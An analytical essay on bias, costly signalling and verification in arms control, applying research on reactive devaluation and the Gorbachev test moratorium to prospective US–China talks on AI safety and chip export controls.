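### The bias blind spot

Many people have heard of the biases psychologists have described, but this does not necessarily make them suspicious of their own judgement. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) argued that people recognise most of these biases in others but not in themselves.

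Twenty-four Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, including reactive devaluation and the tendency to see the media as biased against one's own side. They rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each one, giving themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. The gap could have reflected snobbery, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. These students gave themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. This smaller gap was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases, including reactive devaluation. An official who learns about reactive devaluation may therefore think first of the other delegation.

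Most people who had just shown a bias did not acknowledge it even after reading about it. In a separate study, 91 students compared themselves with other students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70–80% of people do this. When asked how accurate their own ratings had been, only 24% of the 79 accepted that they had been too generous to themselves, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

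In the last experiment, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, with both members of each pair in the same room. Researchers then told one member, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than the low scorer did. The members of these pairs then rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On average, they gave their partner 4.30 out of 7 and themselves 3.57, but this difference came almost entirely from the high scorers. The low scorers gave their partners 3.60 and themselves 3.40, which is not a reliable difference, so the blind spot did not appear equally on both sides.

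Pronin's later review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007), traces the blind spot to two main sources besides the wish to think well of oneself. One is naive realism. The other is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts. Because bias mostly operates outside awareness, they find no sign of it and conclude that they are impartial. They cannot examine other people's thoughts, so they judge others by their actions.

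Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the comparison with 969 people in three samples. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They again found the blind spot, with a difference of about 1.00 standard deviations between people's ratings of themselves and of others, compared with 0.86 in the original. It appeared in both American samples and in a small sample of 45 Hong Kong students who already knew about biases in judgement.

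The replication differed from the original in one important way. Pronin, Lin and Ross had found no significant blind spot for procrastination, fear of public speaking or overoptimistic planning, which people can hardly fail to notice in themselves, and took this as evidence that the blind spot is more than self-flattery. With far more participants, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that people did rate themselves better than others on these weaknesses, by 0.34 standard deviations. This is presumably why FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". Self-flattery probably explains some of the blind spot, but the gap was still clearly larger for biases than for these weaknesses.

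*Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that psychologists have since found the blind spot in several cultures and in investing, medicine, human resources and law, but it does not list diplomacy. Researchers also cannot tell which individuals are wrong, because someone who claims to be less biased than average may be right. They can detect the error only across a group, whose members cannot all be less biased than the group's average. If Washington and Beijing each consider themselves the more objective party, one of them could be correct.

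### From disagreement to pressure

None of this need cause a conflict, since two people can think each other biased and still bargain politely. Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin argued that perceived bias does more damage because it changes how people choose to deal with an opponent. The full chain of reasoning goes like this:

1. I see the issue objectively.
2. You disagree with me.
3. You must therefore be biased.
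4. A biased person will not listen to reason, so talking to you is useless.
5. I will have to use pressure instead.
6. You see my pressure as a sign that I am biased, and you respond with pressure of your own.

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, call this a spiral and tested several of its steps on students. In one study, participants read an interview with a university president about affirmative action, the policy of giving extra consideration to disadvantaged groups. The more participants disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was, according to *Biased About Biases*, Psychology in Action's summary of the experiments. The researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this made no significant difference.

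This supports the link between disagreement and perceived bias, but the evidence is partly correlational. The researchers could choose what the president said, but not the students' opinions on affirmative action. People with strong opinions might also be quicker to accuse others of bias, whatever the subject.

The link between perceived bias and pressure has stronger support, because the researchers controlled the perception directly. Participants imagined dealing with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. Each read a psychological profile that described the senator as either prone to bias or objective. Those who read that the senator was prone to bias were more inclined to attack the senator's credibility and less inclined to listen.

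Psychology in Action reports that nearly all of these participants still favoured cooperation over conflict, but by a smaller margin when the senator seemed biased. Perceived bias alone may therefore not be enough to end negotiations, but it could matter when a government is already close to giving up on them.

People who see the other side as biased may come to think that talking is useless, and so favour pressure. The best evidence for that middle step comes from an earlier pair of experiments. Pronin, Kennedy and Butsch (2006), in *Bombing versus negotiating*, had participants read descriptions of terrorists as either rational and objective or irrational and biased. Those who read the second description were more likely to support military action and less likely to support diplomacy. Their beliefs about whether the terrorists could reason accurately explained the difference, while their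 feelings towards the terrorists did not. Terrorists are an extreme case, and people may be slower to give up on talking to a government with professional diplomats.

Kennedy and Pronin also tested how people respond to pressure. Participants thought an opponent who used competitive tactics was more biased than one who cooperated, and they were more willing to respond aggressively and less hopeful about a peaceful solution. Together, the experiments suggest a spiral in which perceived bias leads to aggression, which then makes each side seem more biased to the other. But each experiment tested only one part of the spiral, mostly with imaginary opponents. To show that the whole spiral occurs, researchers would have to follow the same two parties through several rounds and measure whether perceived bias rose before each escalation.

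False polarisation could make the spiral start earlier. If people overestimate a disagreement, and larger disagreements make an opponent seem more biased, then much of the bias they see could come from the part of the disagreement they imagine. This inference is plausible, but it combines findings from separate experiments.

### When a state's own arms look defensive

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar spiral between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). The spiral builds on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The second state arms in response, and both can end up worse off even though neither intended to attack.

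A security dilemma can arise without any misjudgement, because a government that cannot be sure of its rival's intentions may reasonably prepare for the worst. Jervis argued that governments often make the dilemma worse because they do not realise how threatening their own weapons look. They know the weapons are for defence and assume the rival knows it too. He cites John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state for most of the 1950s, who said that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew the Americans were not aggressors.

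A government that believes its rival knows its weapons are defensive has trouble explaining why the rival arms in response. By this reasoning, if the Soviet Union knew that American weapons were defensive, it could not be arming out of fear and must have had another purpose. This is naive realism applied to weapons, because the government assumes that a rival who claims to feel threatened must be mistaken or have a hidden motive.

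AI could produce the same pattern. Suppose an American agency develops a model that finds flaws in power grid software, and uses it to repair the American grid. Chinese officials would notice that the model could also find flaws in their grid. If China built a similar model, American officials might see it as a weapon while thinking of their own as a repair tool. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and neither side can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A model that finds software flaws meets at least the second condition, because the same search can be used for repair or attack.

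The psychological experiments support this account only indirectly. Participants judged whether an opponent was biased, whereas governments in a security dilemma worry about whether a rival is hostile, and a hostile rival may be rational. The experiments also did not test Jervis's more specific claim that people expect an opponent to recognise their good intentions. The evidence for that claim is mainly historical.

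Jervis distinguished the spiral, in which an arms race grows out of misunderstanding, from cases in which one state really is aggressive and takes restraint as weakness. A government whose rival is building up forces may be in either situation. Remembering that its own weapons look threatening would help it avoid mistaking a fearful rival for an aggressive one, but it would still need evidence of what the rival intends.

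## The view that discounting a rival's offer is reasonable

A rival's offer can itself be evidence of what the rival intends. Governments rarely propose things that would harm them, so an American official who cannot tell whom a draft would favour learns something from knowing that Beijing sent it, just as a buyer learns something about a used car from the owner's eagerness to sell. On this view, much of what psychologists call reactive devaluation is ordinary caution, and an official who ignored who wrote the draft would be ignoring relevant evidence.

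### How far the inference goes

Floyd Spence, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, took this reasoning too far when discussing SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons. He said the Russians would not accept a treaty that went against their interests, which was a fair assumption. But he added that if a treaty was in their best interests, "it cannot be in our best interest". This second claim expresses the fixed-pie belief and does not follow from the first.

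Suppose that of 100 possible treaties, 30 would benefit both the United States and the Soviet Union, 30 only the United States, 30 only the Soviet Union, and 10 neither. A treaty picked at random has a 60% chance of benefiting the United States. The Soviet Union would accept only the 60 that benefit it, and 30 of those also benefit the United States, so Soviet acceptance should lower an American's estimate from 60% to 50%. Spence's rule would lower it to zero, which is correct only if no treaty could benefit both countries.

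A rival's approval can even make an offer more likely to be good. If 40 of 100 possible treaties would benefit both countries, 10 only the United States, 20 only the Soviet Union and 30 neither, Soviet acceptance raises the chance that a treaty is good for the United States from 50% to 67%. This happens when the two countries' interests mostly coincide, as they might on preventing an accidental war.

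The other side's approval also suggests that it will keep its word. In the spring of 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a peace plan negotiated by unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations. They asked each person to imagine poll results from both peoples. Imagined Palestinian support had no measurable effect on whether participants thought the plan was good for Israel. When the two peoples' imagined reactions matched, participants thought the plan was more likely to work, and 55% would have voted for it, compared with 46% otherwise. Chance could explain the difference in votes. The imagined polls had only a small effect on what participants believed about Palestinian opinion, so the survey is weak evidence that people avoid Spence's mistake.

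### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the exact size of a reasonable discount. It is a formula for revising a probability after receiving new information, based on how likely that information would have been under each possibility.

Suppose a plan is worth +10 to an official's country if it is mutually beneficial and −10 if it is one-sided. From the text alone, the official thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it is mutually beneficial. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, so the official would accept.

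The official then learns that the rival proposed the plan. They believe the rival would offer it with probability 0.3 if it were mutually beneficial and 0.6 if it were one-sided. By Bayes' rule, the probability of mutual benefit is now:

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The expected value falls to about −1.4, so the official makes no mistake in reasoning when they reject a plan they would have accepted from an unnamed author.

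Now suppose the rival also accepts inspection. The official thinks a rival with a mutually beneficial plan has nothing to hide, so the probability that it would offer the plan and accept inspectors is still 0.3. For a one-sided plan, the probability that it would do both is 0.05. The probability that the plan is mutually beneficial is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.90.

| What the official knows | Probability of mutual benefit | Expected value |
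|---|---|---|
| The terms only | 0.60 | +2 |
| The rival offered the plan | 0.43 | −1.4 |
| The rival offered it and accepts inspection | 0.90 | +8 |

In this example, refusing inspectors would prove that the plan was one-sided. That inference is too strict, because honest governments have secrets too. If a rival with a mutually beneficial plan accepted inspectors only half the time, acceptance would raise the probability that the plan was mutually beneficial to 0.82, and refusal would lower it to 0.29.

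The example also shows that a modest change in people's estimates can produce a large change in a count of yes and no answers. If every pedestrian in the 1986 survey had started with the official's beliefs, approval of the disarmament plan would have fallen from 100% under the analysts' name to zero under Gorbachev's, even though each person's estimate would have fallen only from 0.60 to 0.43. The actual difference of 36 points may therefore be reasonable, even though it seems too large for a name alone to justify.

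However, Bayes' rule does not justify every discount. For the official's estimate to fall to 0.2, the rival would have to be six times as likely to offer a one-sided plan as a mutually beneficial one. An official might believe this, perhaps because naive realism leads them to assume that the rival always has a hidden purpose. Their estimate would then be distorted even though the arithmetic was correct, because Bayes' rule cannot correct the beliefs put into it.

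Spence's belief is the extreme case. If someone assigns mutual benefit a probability of zero, it stays at zero under Bayes' rule whatever the rival does, even opening every laboratory to inspectors.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

If the rival in the example had instead promised that its plan was fair, the promise would have changed little, because a rival with a one-sided plan would have said the same. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can enforce or check. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek describes credibility as a central problem in many strategic questions, including why wars start.

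Cheap talk is sometimes useful. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) credits the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel with showing that it can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer. In their model, a sender sends a message about something the receiver does not know, and the receiver then chooses what to do.

Suppose Beijing reports an AI incident through the incident channel. It knows the severity on a scale from 0 to 1, where every value was equally likely beforehand. Washington wants its response to match the true severity, but Beijing wants a response 0.1 lower, to avoid foreign attention. Washington cannot trust an exact figure, because Beijing would understate it, Washington would correct for that, and Beijing would understate it further.

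Two vaguer messages would be believable, though. Beijing could call incidents below 0.7 "minor" and those above 0.7 "serious", and Washington would respond at the average of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. For an incident of exactly 0.7, Beijing would want a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it would have no reason to prefer either word. It would do better by saying "minor" below 0.7 and "serious" above it, so it would tell the truth in both cases. If Beijing wanted the response to be 0.25 lower than Washington did, the dividing line would reach 1, the top of the scale, so Beijing would call everything minor and Washington would learn nothing from the message.

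A costly signal can persuade even when interests are further apart. Political scientists have long recognised two ways to send one: a government can accept a loss in advance, or it can arrange to suffer later if it breaks its word. Accepting inspectors is closer to the second, because cheating then carries a risk of exposure. The size of the burden matters less than whether a dishonest government would find it harder to bear than an honest one. If both could afford a huge expense equally well, it would not help a rival tell them apart.

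Kydd (2000) put this condition into a formal model of reassurance between states that distrust each other. In the model, trustworthy states can reassure one another if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Kydd applied the model to Gorbachev and argued that his attempts at reassurance succeeded when he made sacrifices such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. A Soviet government planning to attack Western Europe would have lost a great deal by giving up forces in Eastern Europe.

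### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985

One of Gorbachev's earlier moves was much harder to interpret. In July 1985 he proposed that both superpowers stop testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union stopped on 6 August, and Gorbachev said the pause would continue beyond the end of the year only if the United States stopped testing too.

Washington quickly rejected Gorbachev's proposal. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, noted in *Reply to Gorbachev's Letter of July 28, 1985* that the administration had done so publicly before the president had formally answered the letter. Officials had an argument for the rejection, although it looks like reactive devaluation. They said the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*. If so, Moscow would have given up almost nothing by pausing briefly, and a Soviet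 government with no interest in disarmament could have announced the same pause.

On 5 December, Gorbachev added that if the United States joined the halt, American inspectors could visit Soviet test sites to settle doubts about cheating. Time magazine reported that the administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, began to listen, and that Reagan proposed a meeting of experts on verification. This shift is in the direction the worked example predicts.

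Reagan still refused to stop testing. In a statement of 19 December (Reagan Library, 1985), the White House welcomed visits to each other's test sites but treated the moratorium as a separate question. It said the Soviet Union had broken an earlier halt about 25 years before, with some 40 explosions in several weeks. This objection was an inference from past conduct, and inspections could have answered it. The White House also argued that the United States needed tests to keep its nuclear deterrent reliable, which would have been just as true if Gorbachev had been entirely sincere.

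This difficulty is easy to miss in the worked example, because the figure of 0.05 makes sense only if a plan is one-sided because the rival means to cheat. Inspectors can catch cheating, but a rival may accept them willingly if the terms favour it even when both sides comply. A test ban, for example, would have blocked the parts of Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, that needed nuclear explosions. On 28 December, the United States tested a device meant to turn a nuclear explosion into an X-ray beam that could destroy missiles. Time suggested that Soviet fear of this programme might explain Gorbachev's new flexibility.

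The December offer also carried little risk for Moscow. It knew that Washington opposed a halt, so it would probably not have to allow the inspections it offered. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had not taken up Reagan's invitation to send experts to a test in Nevada, and a White House spokesman complained that "they never showed". But that invitation suited Washington, because it would have let American testing continue. Each government offered openness on terms that fitted its existing policy, and each had some reason to be suspicious of the other's offer.

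#### Monitors in Kazakhstan

A more convincing signal came in July 1986, when American seismologists set up instruments around the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, although the United States had not joined the moratorium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had raised $1 million for the project. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who helped arrange it, describes it in the interview *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019).

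Secret tests would now have been much riskier for Moscow. Hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, strongly opposed letting the American monitors in, which suggests that Moscow was giving up something real. Afterwards Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, and his adviser Evgeny Velikhov had to tell him that the Americans were already there. Models of signalling usually treat a state as a single decision-maker, but here an adviser had acted ahead of the leadership. The monitors' arrival was therefore weaker evidence of Soviet intentions than it must have seemed in Washington, and Gorbachev's decision to let them stay was better evidence than their arrival.

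The moratorium also became more informative as it went on. It lasted until February 1987, and a recently completed round of tests is a much weaker explanation for an 18-month pause than for a five-month one.

These signals impressed many members of Congress, who pressed the administration to join the halt, but it did not. Von Hippel believes the administration wanted to develop new kinds of weapons and raised the possibility of Soviet cheating to limit the moratorium's political effect. He campaigned for a test ban and is not a neutral witness, but the White House did say openly that it needed to keep testing. Officials' public doubts are therefore poor evidence of what they believed about Gorbachev. According to von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, Congress voted in 1992 to end American testing in response to a later Soviet halt that Russia had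 continued.

Different audiences can draw different conclusions from the same costly signal, contrary to an assumption that Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) criticise in *The Price of Peace*. In their survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, costly signals widened disagreement because the Americans who least needed reassurance changed their minds most.

A sceptic whose trust in a rival rises less than another person's after the same signal is not necessarily biased. Suppose a signal is six times as likely to come from a sincere rival as from an insincere one. A person who gave sincerity a probability of 0.50 should move to 0.86, while a sceptic who gave it 0.05 should move only to 0.24. The sceptic's probability rises by about half as much, but both people multiply their odds by six, so a fair comparison would use odds.

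### Telling bias from inference

If people discount a rival's offer only because they draw inferences from its source, the discount should disappear when knowing who made the offer adds no information. Psychologists reply that the discount seems to persist both when a proposal's terms are clear and when the person making the offer is not an opponent. Either finding would be hard to explain as inference, but the existing evidence for both is less decisive than it sounds.

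Maoz and colleagues found that a peace plan's supposed author affected ratings even when participants read detailed descriptions of the plan. But a reader who understands a plan's terms may still not know what it will lead to. The proposal "Halve the long-range missiles" is clear, but whether it would make Americans safer depends on what other weapons the Soviet Union has and whether it would comply. The author's name may be relevant to both. Readers would have to know a plan's consequences as well as its terms before we could rule out that they were inferring something from its author.

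The usual example of an offer from a non-opponent is the Stanford divestment experiment. The university was not the students' enemy, but it had its own interests. If the students assumed that it wanted to quiet the protests by conceding as little as possible, its choice of a plan was evidence that the plan was the smaller concession. Inference, as well as reactance, would then explain why each plan looked smaller when the university chose it. A better test would use an offer from someone who wants exactly what the recipient wants.

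Contradictory judgements do not prove bias either. Israeli Arabs and Jewish hawks each thought the dovish government's proposal favoured the other side, and they could not both be right. But people who start with different beliefs about a government can reason correctly from the fact that it made a proposal and still reach opposite conclusions. The result is strong evidence of bias only if both groups started with reasonable beliefs, and the researchers would have had to measure those beliefs to find out.

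An ordinary attribution experiment cannot separate bias from inference, because changing the author's name changes the evidence too. Four other designs could.

| Design | Prediction if people only infer | Prediction if people are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Readers know exactly what they will gain or lose | No discount | A discount remains |
| A lottery decides which draft the rival must submit | No discount | A discount remains |
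| The rival accepts a risk that an insincere rival would avoid | The discount shrinks as much as Bayes' rule requires | The discount shrinks too little |
| Readers state their beliefs before learning who the author is | The discount matches those beliefs | The discount is larger than those beliefs justify |

The cleanest test would offer participants a fixed sum of money, guaranteed by the experimenter, and vary only whether a rival or a neutral person suggested it. Because the sum is guaranteed, anyone who values it less when a rival suggests it is not inferring anything about its worth. Participants may still dislike doing what a rival wants, which is a preference rather than an error, so researchers would need to ask what the offer is worth separately from whether participants would accept it.

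The lottery allows for more realistic proposals, whose consequences nobody knows for certain. Participants would know that the rival had neither written nor chosen the draft it handed over, so they could infer nothing about the terms from the rival's name. They could still infer something about whether the rival would comply, so the draft would have to propose a self-enforcing deal, such as a simultaneous exchange.

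*The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* instead keeps the offer's author the same and varies the rival's response. This design shows that people use the rival's reaction as information, but not whether they give it too much weight.

To find that out, researchers would have to ask participants for the estimates used in the worked example, which are how likely the plan is to benefit both sides and how likely the rival would be to offer it if it did and if it didn't. If a participant's answers imply a probability of 0.43 that the plan is mutually beneficial, but they report 0.25 once they learn the author's name, inference doesn't explain the difference of 0.18. The order of the questions matters, because participants who had already rejected the plan could choose numbers that made the rejection look reasonable.

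## The view that interests and verification decide, and perception matters little

Two governments can understand an offer perfectly and still have good reasons to refuse it. On this view, the United States and China have such reasons because their interests conflict and neither can check the other's promises without learning secrets the other needs to protect.

The 2024 talks in Geneva fit this account. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American experts described the greatest shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, likewise writes that the two sides came expecting different conversations. Better preparation might have aligned their expectations,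 but the disagreement would have remained, because the Chinese delegation wanted chips and the Americans knew this and did not want to supply them.

Some of the suspicion also looks accurate. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. McGuire openly recommends combining safety talks with "maximum pressure" to widen the American lead. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world", according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese official could conclude from such statements, without any bias, that Washington wants to stay ahead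 and write the rules.

### Chips for safety

Singer uses "chips for safety" to mean a deal in which the United States eases its export controls on advanced chips and China commits to stronger AI safety measures. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who once supported the controls, told The Wire China that loosening or removing them would be "a trade worth considering" if it secured an agreement. In return, both governments would review models before release and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mallaby would not give up the controls unilaterally.

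McGuire thinks such a trade would help China catch up and leave Washington hoping Beijing would keep its word. Singer also rejects it. At Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander oppose any exchange of chips for limits on Chinese open models, and want export controls kept out of the safety talks.

A simple model shows where they disagree. Suppose China would gain *g* from looser controls and the United States would lose *h*. China would lose *s* from its safety commitments, and the United States would gain *v* if China kept them, which has probability *p*. Both sides gain overall only if *g* is greater than *s* and *pv* is greater than *h*.

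If *g* and *h* are both 6, *s* is 4 and *v* is 10, the trade works when *p* is 0.9 but fails when *p* is 0.5. Mallaby doubts that the controls achieve much, which makes *h* small. McGuire thinks they matter a lot and that China is unlikely to comply, which makes *h* large and *p* small. They could agree on what the deal says and still disagree about whether to sign it.

The exchange is also hard to time, because delivered chips keep working if the agreement collapses, whereas a government can stop testing its models at any time. Washington could deliver the chips in stages, but it would then have to check compliance at each stage.

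The United States has also been allowing sales of some chips that it might otherwise offer in negotiations. In December 2025, Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some approved chips. Beijing may therefore value those chips less than the American debate assumes, perhaps because it wants to protect its own chip industry. This is weaker evidence about how Beijing values the most advanced chips, which Washington was still withholding.

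### Leading and following

Bessent argues that the American lead makes talks possible. He told CNBC in May, in remarks quoted by Domino Theory, that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China "were this far ahead of us". McGuire goes further, arguing that Beijing will accept real limits only when it sees little chance of catching up and fears what American models could do. McGuire put the lead at eight months and thought tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, also favours tighter controls and expects a large lead to help it engage with Chinese experts on safety.

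It is uncertain whether controls can produce such a lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and notes that it narrowed while Washington tightened the controls. McGuire blames loopholes, including smuggling and rented access to chips abroad, and expects the shortage to hurt China more as models need more computing power. The narrowing weakens any strategy that depends on a long lead, although the gap might have closed faster without the controls.

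The corresponding argument on the Chinese side is that restraint would lock China into second place. McGuire cites strategists in the People's Liberation Army who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, sees a parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. But the scholar Xue Lan told Pekingnology that, although the fear of falling behind exists, China is already in the leading group on AI.

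The second-place argument applies to some limits more than others. If both countries stopped developing stronger models today, the United States would keep its lead. If they instead agreed on a ceiling somewhat above the best American model, China could catch up while the Americans waited. The United States should therefore prefer a freeze and China a ceiling, even if both fear the same accident.

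### What an inspector would need to see

Even a rule that suited both governments would need checking. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector has to confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that nobody is using other chips in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the need to confirm that model test results are authentic.

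| Commitment | What the inspector must establish | What this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on training | Where the chips are and what they have been running | Data-centre sites, training code and data |
| A test before release | That the developer tested the model it released, and reported the result honestly | The model itself, dangerous test questions, hacking abilities |
| An incident report | What happened, when the developer knew, and whether it hid other incidents | Security flaws, internal records, secret uses of AI |

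#### Training limits

Inspectors first have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail.

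They envisage inspectors at declared sites with continuing physical access, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. The inspectors would also rerun declared work. A rerun is convincing because the inspector can compare its result with the developer's claim, but it requires the inspector to have the code and data, which a developer would least like a rival to have.

Outside sensors could reveal less. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current entering one AI chip and compared it with recordings of permitted work. The method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among other work, typically within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and a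 real system could combine its sensors, but the method was tested on far fewer chips than a data centre contains. The monitor could also miss later violations without warning if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was making the reference recordings.

A training limit might not stop progress anyway, since developers can find better methods in small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. The paper lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Several of them, such as full-time auditors in AI companies, interviews with researchers and automated review of their code, would place outsiders close to the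 work. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, but those inspectors work for the American government, and few companies would welcome an auditor who might report to a rival state.

#### Tests and incident reports

A pre-release test looks easier to check because an inspector could question the public product, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would miss models a government uses in secret. They add that a dishonest developer might recognise the test and change the model's answers. The inspector would need evidence that the tested model is the one in use, and probably some way to run the test independently.

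The test questions can be dangerous too. Singer wants the two countries to discuss how to organise attempts to make a model misbehave, but not to share the prompts they use to extract sensitive information or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. An inspector who hadn't seen those prompts would have trouble judging whether the other country's test was hard enough.

In the invented 72-hour rule, the inspector would need internal messages and logs to establish when the developer first knew of the incident. Confirming that there had been no other incidents would require much wider access, because a lack of reports could mean either that nothing had happened or that incidents had been hidden. A full report might also describe a weakness that the reporting country had not yet fixed. China has reason to worry about this. Former officials say in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US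 security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

#### When openness is itself a danger

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it gives the other side a military advantage. Their formal model begins with an agreement without inspections, in which one government may secretly arm and the other relies on its own intelligence. Leaving aside how much governments discount the future, the agreement can hold if:

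[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a round of cheating succeeds, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for complying. The cheater loses that reward if its success becomes visible or if the other side detects a failed attempt, which happens with probability τ.

Suppose λ is 0.1, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, so the temptation on the right-hand side is 4. If *S* is 10, the agreement can hold when τ is at least one third. If *S* is 5, τ must be at least 0.78. Inspections can raise τ, but they may also make the inspected country easier to attack. AI could be harder than the formula implies, because a secretly trained model might stay secret even after it worked.

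In the model, agreement can be impossible even when both governments know all these values and understand the terms. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in history. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement limited only large warships, which spies could count. Iraq later obstructed weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow its government.

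New technology could make the conflict less severe. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring at a data centre's connection to the outside world, without a processor that both sides must trust. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of checking, from features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, but they warn that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. McGuire's claim that an agreement would be "impossible to verify" is therefore too broad as a permanent judgement, but reasonable for a strict training limit signed today.

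### Politics and profit

Negotiators also have to satisfy people at home who would bear the costs. In the US Senate, Republican James Lankford supported talks, while Democrat Richard Blumenthal feared they would lead to theft of intellectual property, according to Semafor. Congress was meanwhile considering tighter rules on chips. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to verify that their chips stayed in authorised places. A president who traded away export controls on chips could face opposition from both parties.

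Companies want different things from a deal. Nvidia gains from selling more chips to China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial reason to want those chips withheld, whatever its safety concerns. Chinese developers rely on open models to spread their technology, so Brookings expects China to see pressure against open models as an attempt to hold it back. Rivalry also makes domestic safety rules harder to pass in both countries. Baker and colleagues cite American lobbyists who argued that strict rules would give China the advantage. They also cite China's retreat from stricter proposals amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

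Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty about a rival, for instance after a change of leader, can lead states to try an agreement they previously thought unnecessary or too risky.

### What this view predicts

If interests and verification decide, the two countries should reach agreements when both benefit and when compliance is easy to check or doesn't need checking, regardless of who makes the proposal. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons fits this view. Brookings notes that each country wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons and did not make its restraint depend on the other's. The incident channel also fits, because it requires little of either country and, as far as the public terms show, neither has to admit inspectors.

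Sharing safety techniques should be possible too. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Matt Sheehan imagines a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, and suggests that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Each side would have its own reason to adopt the technique, so neither would need to inspect the other.

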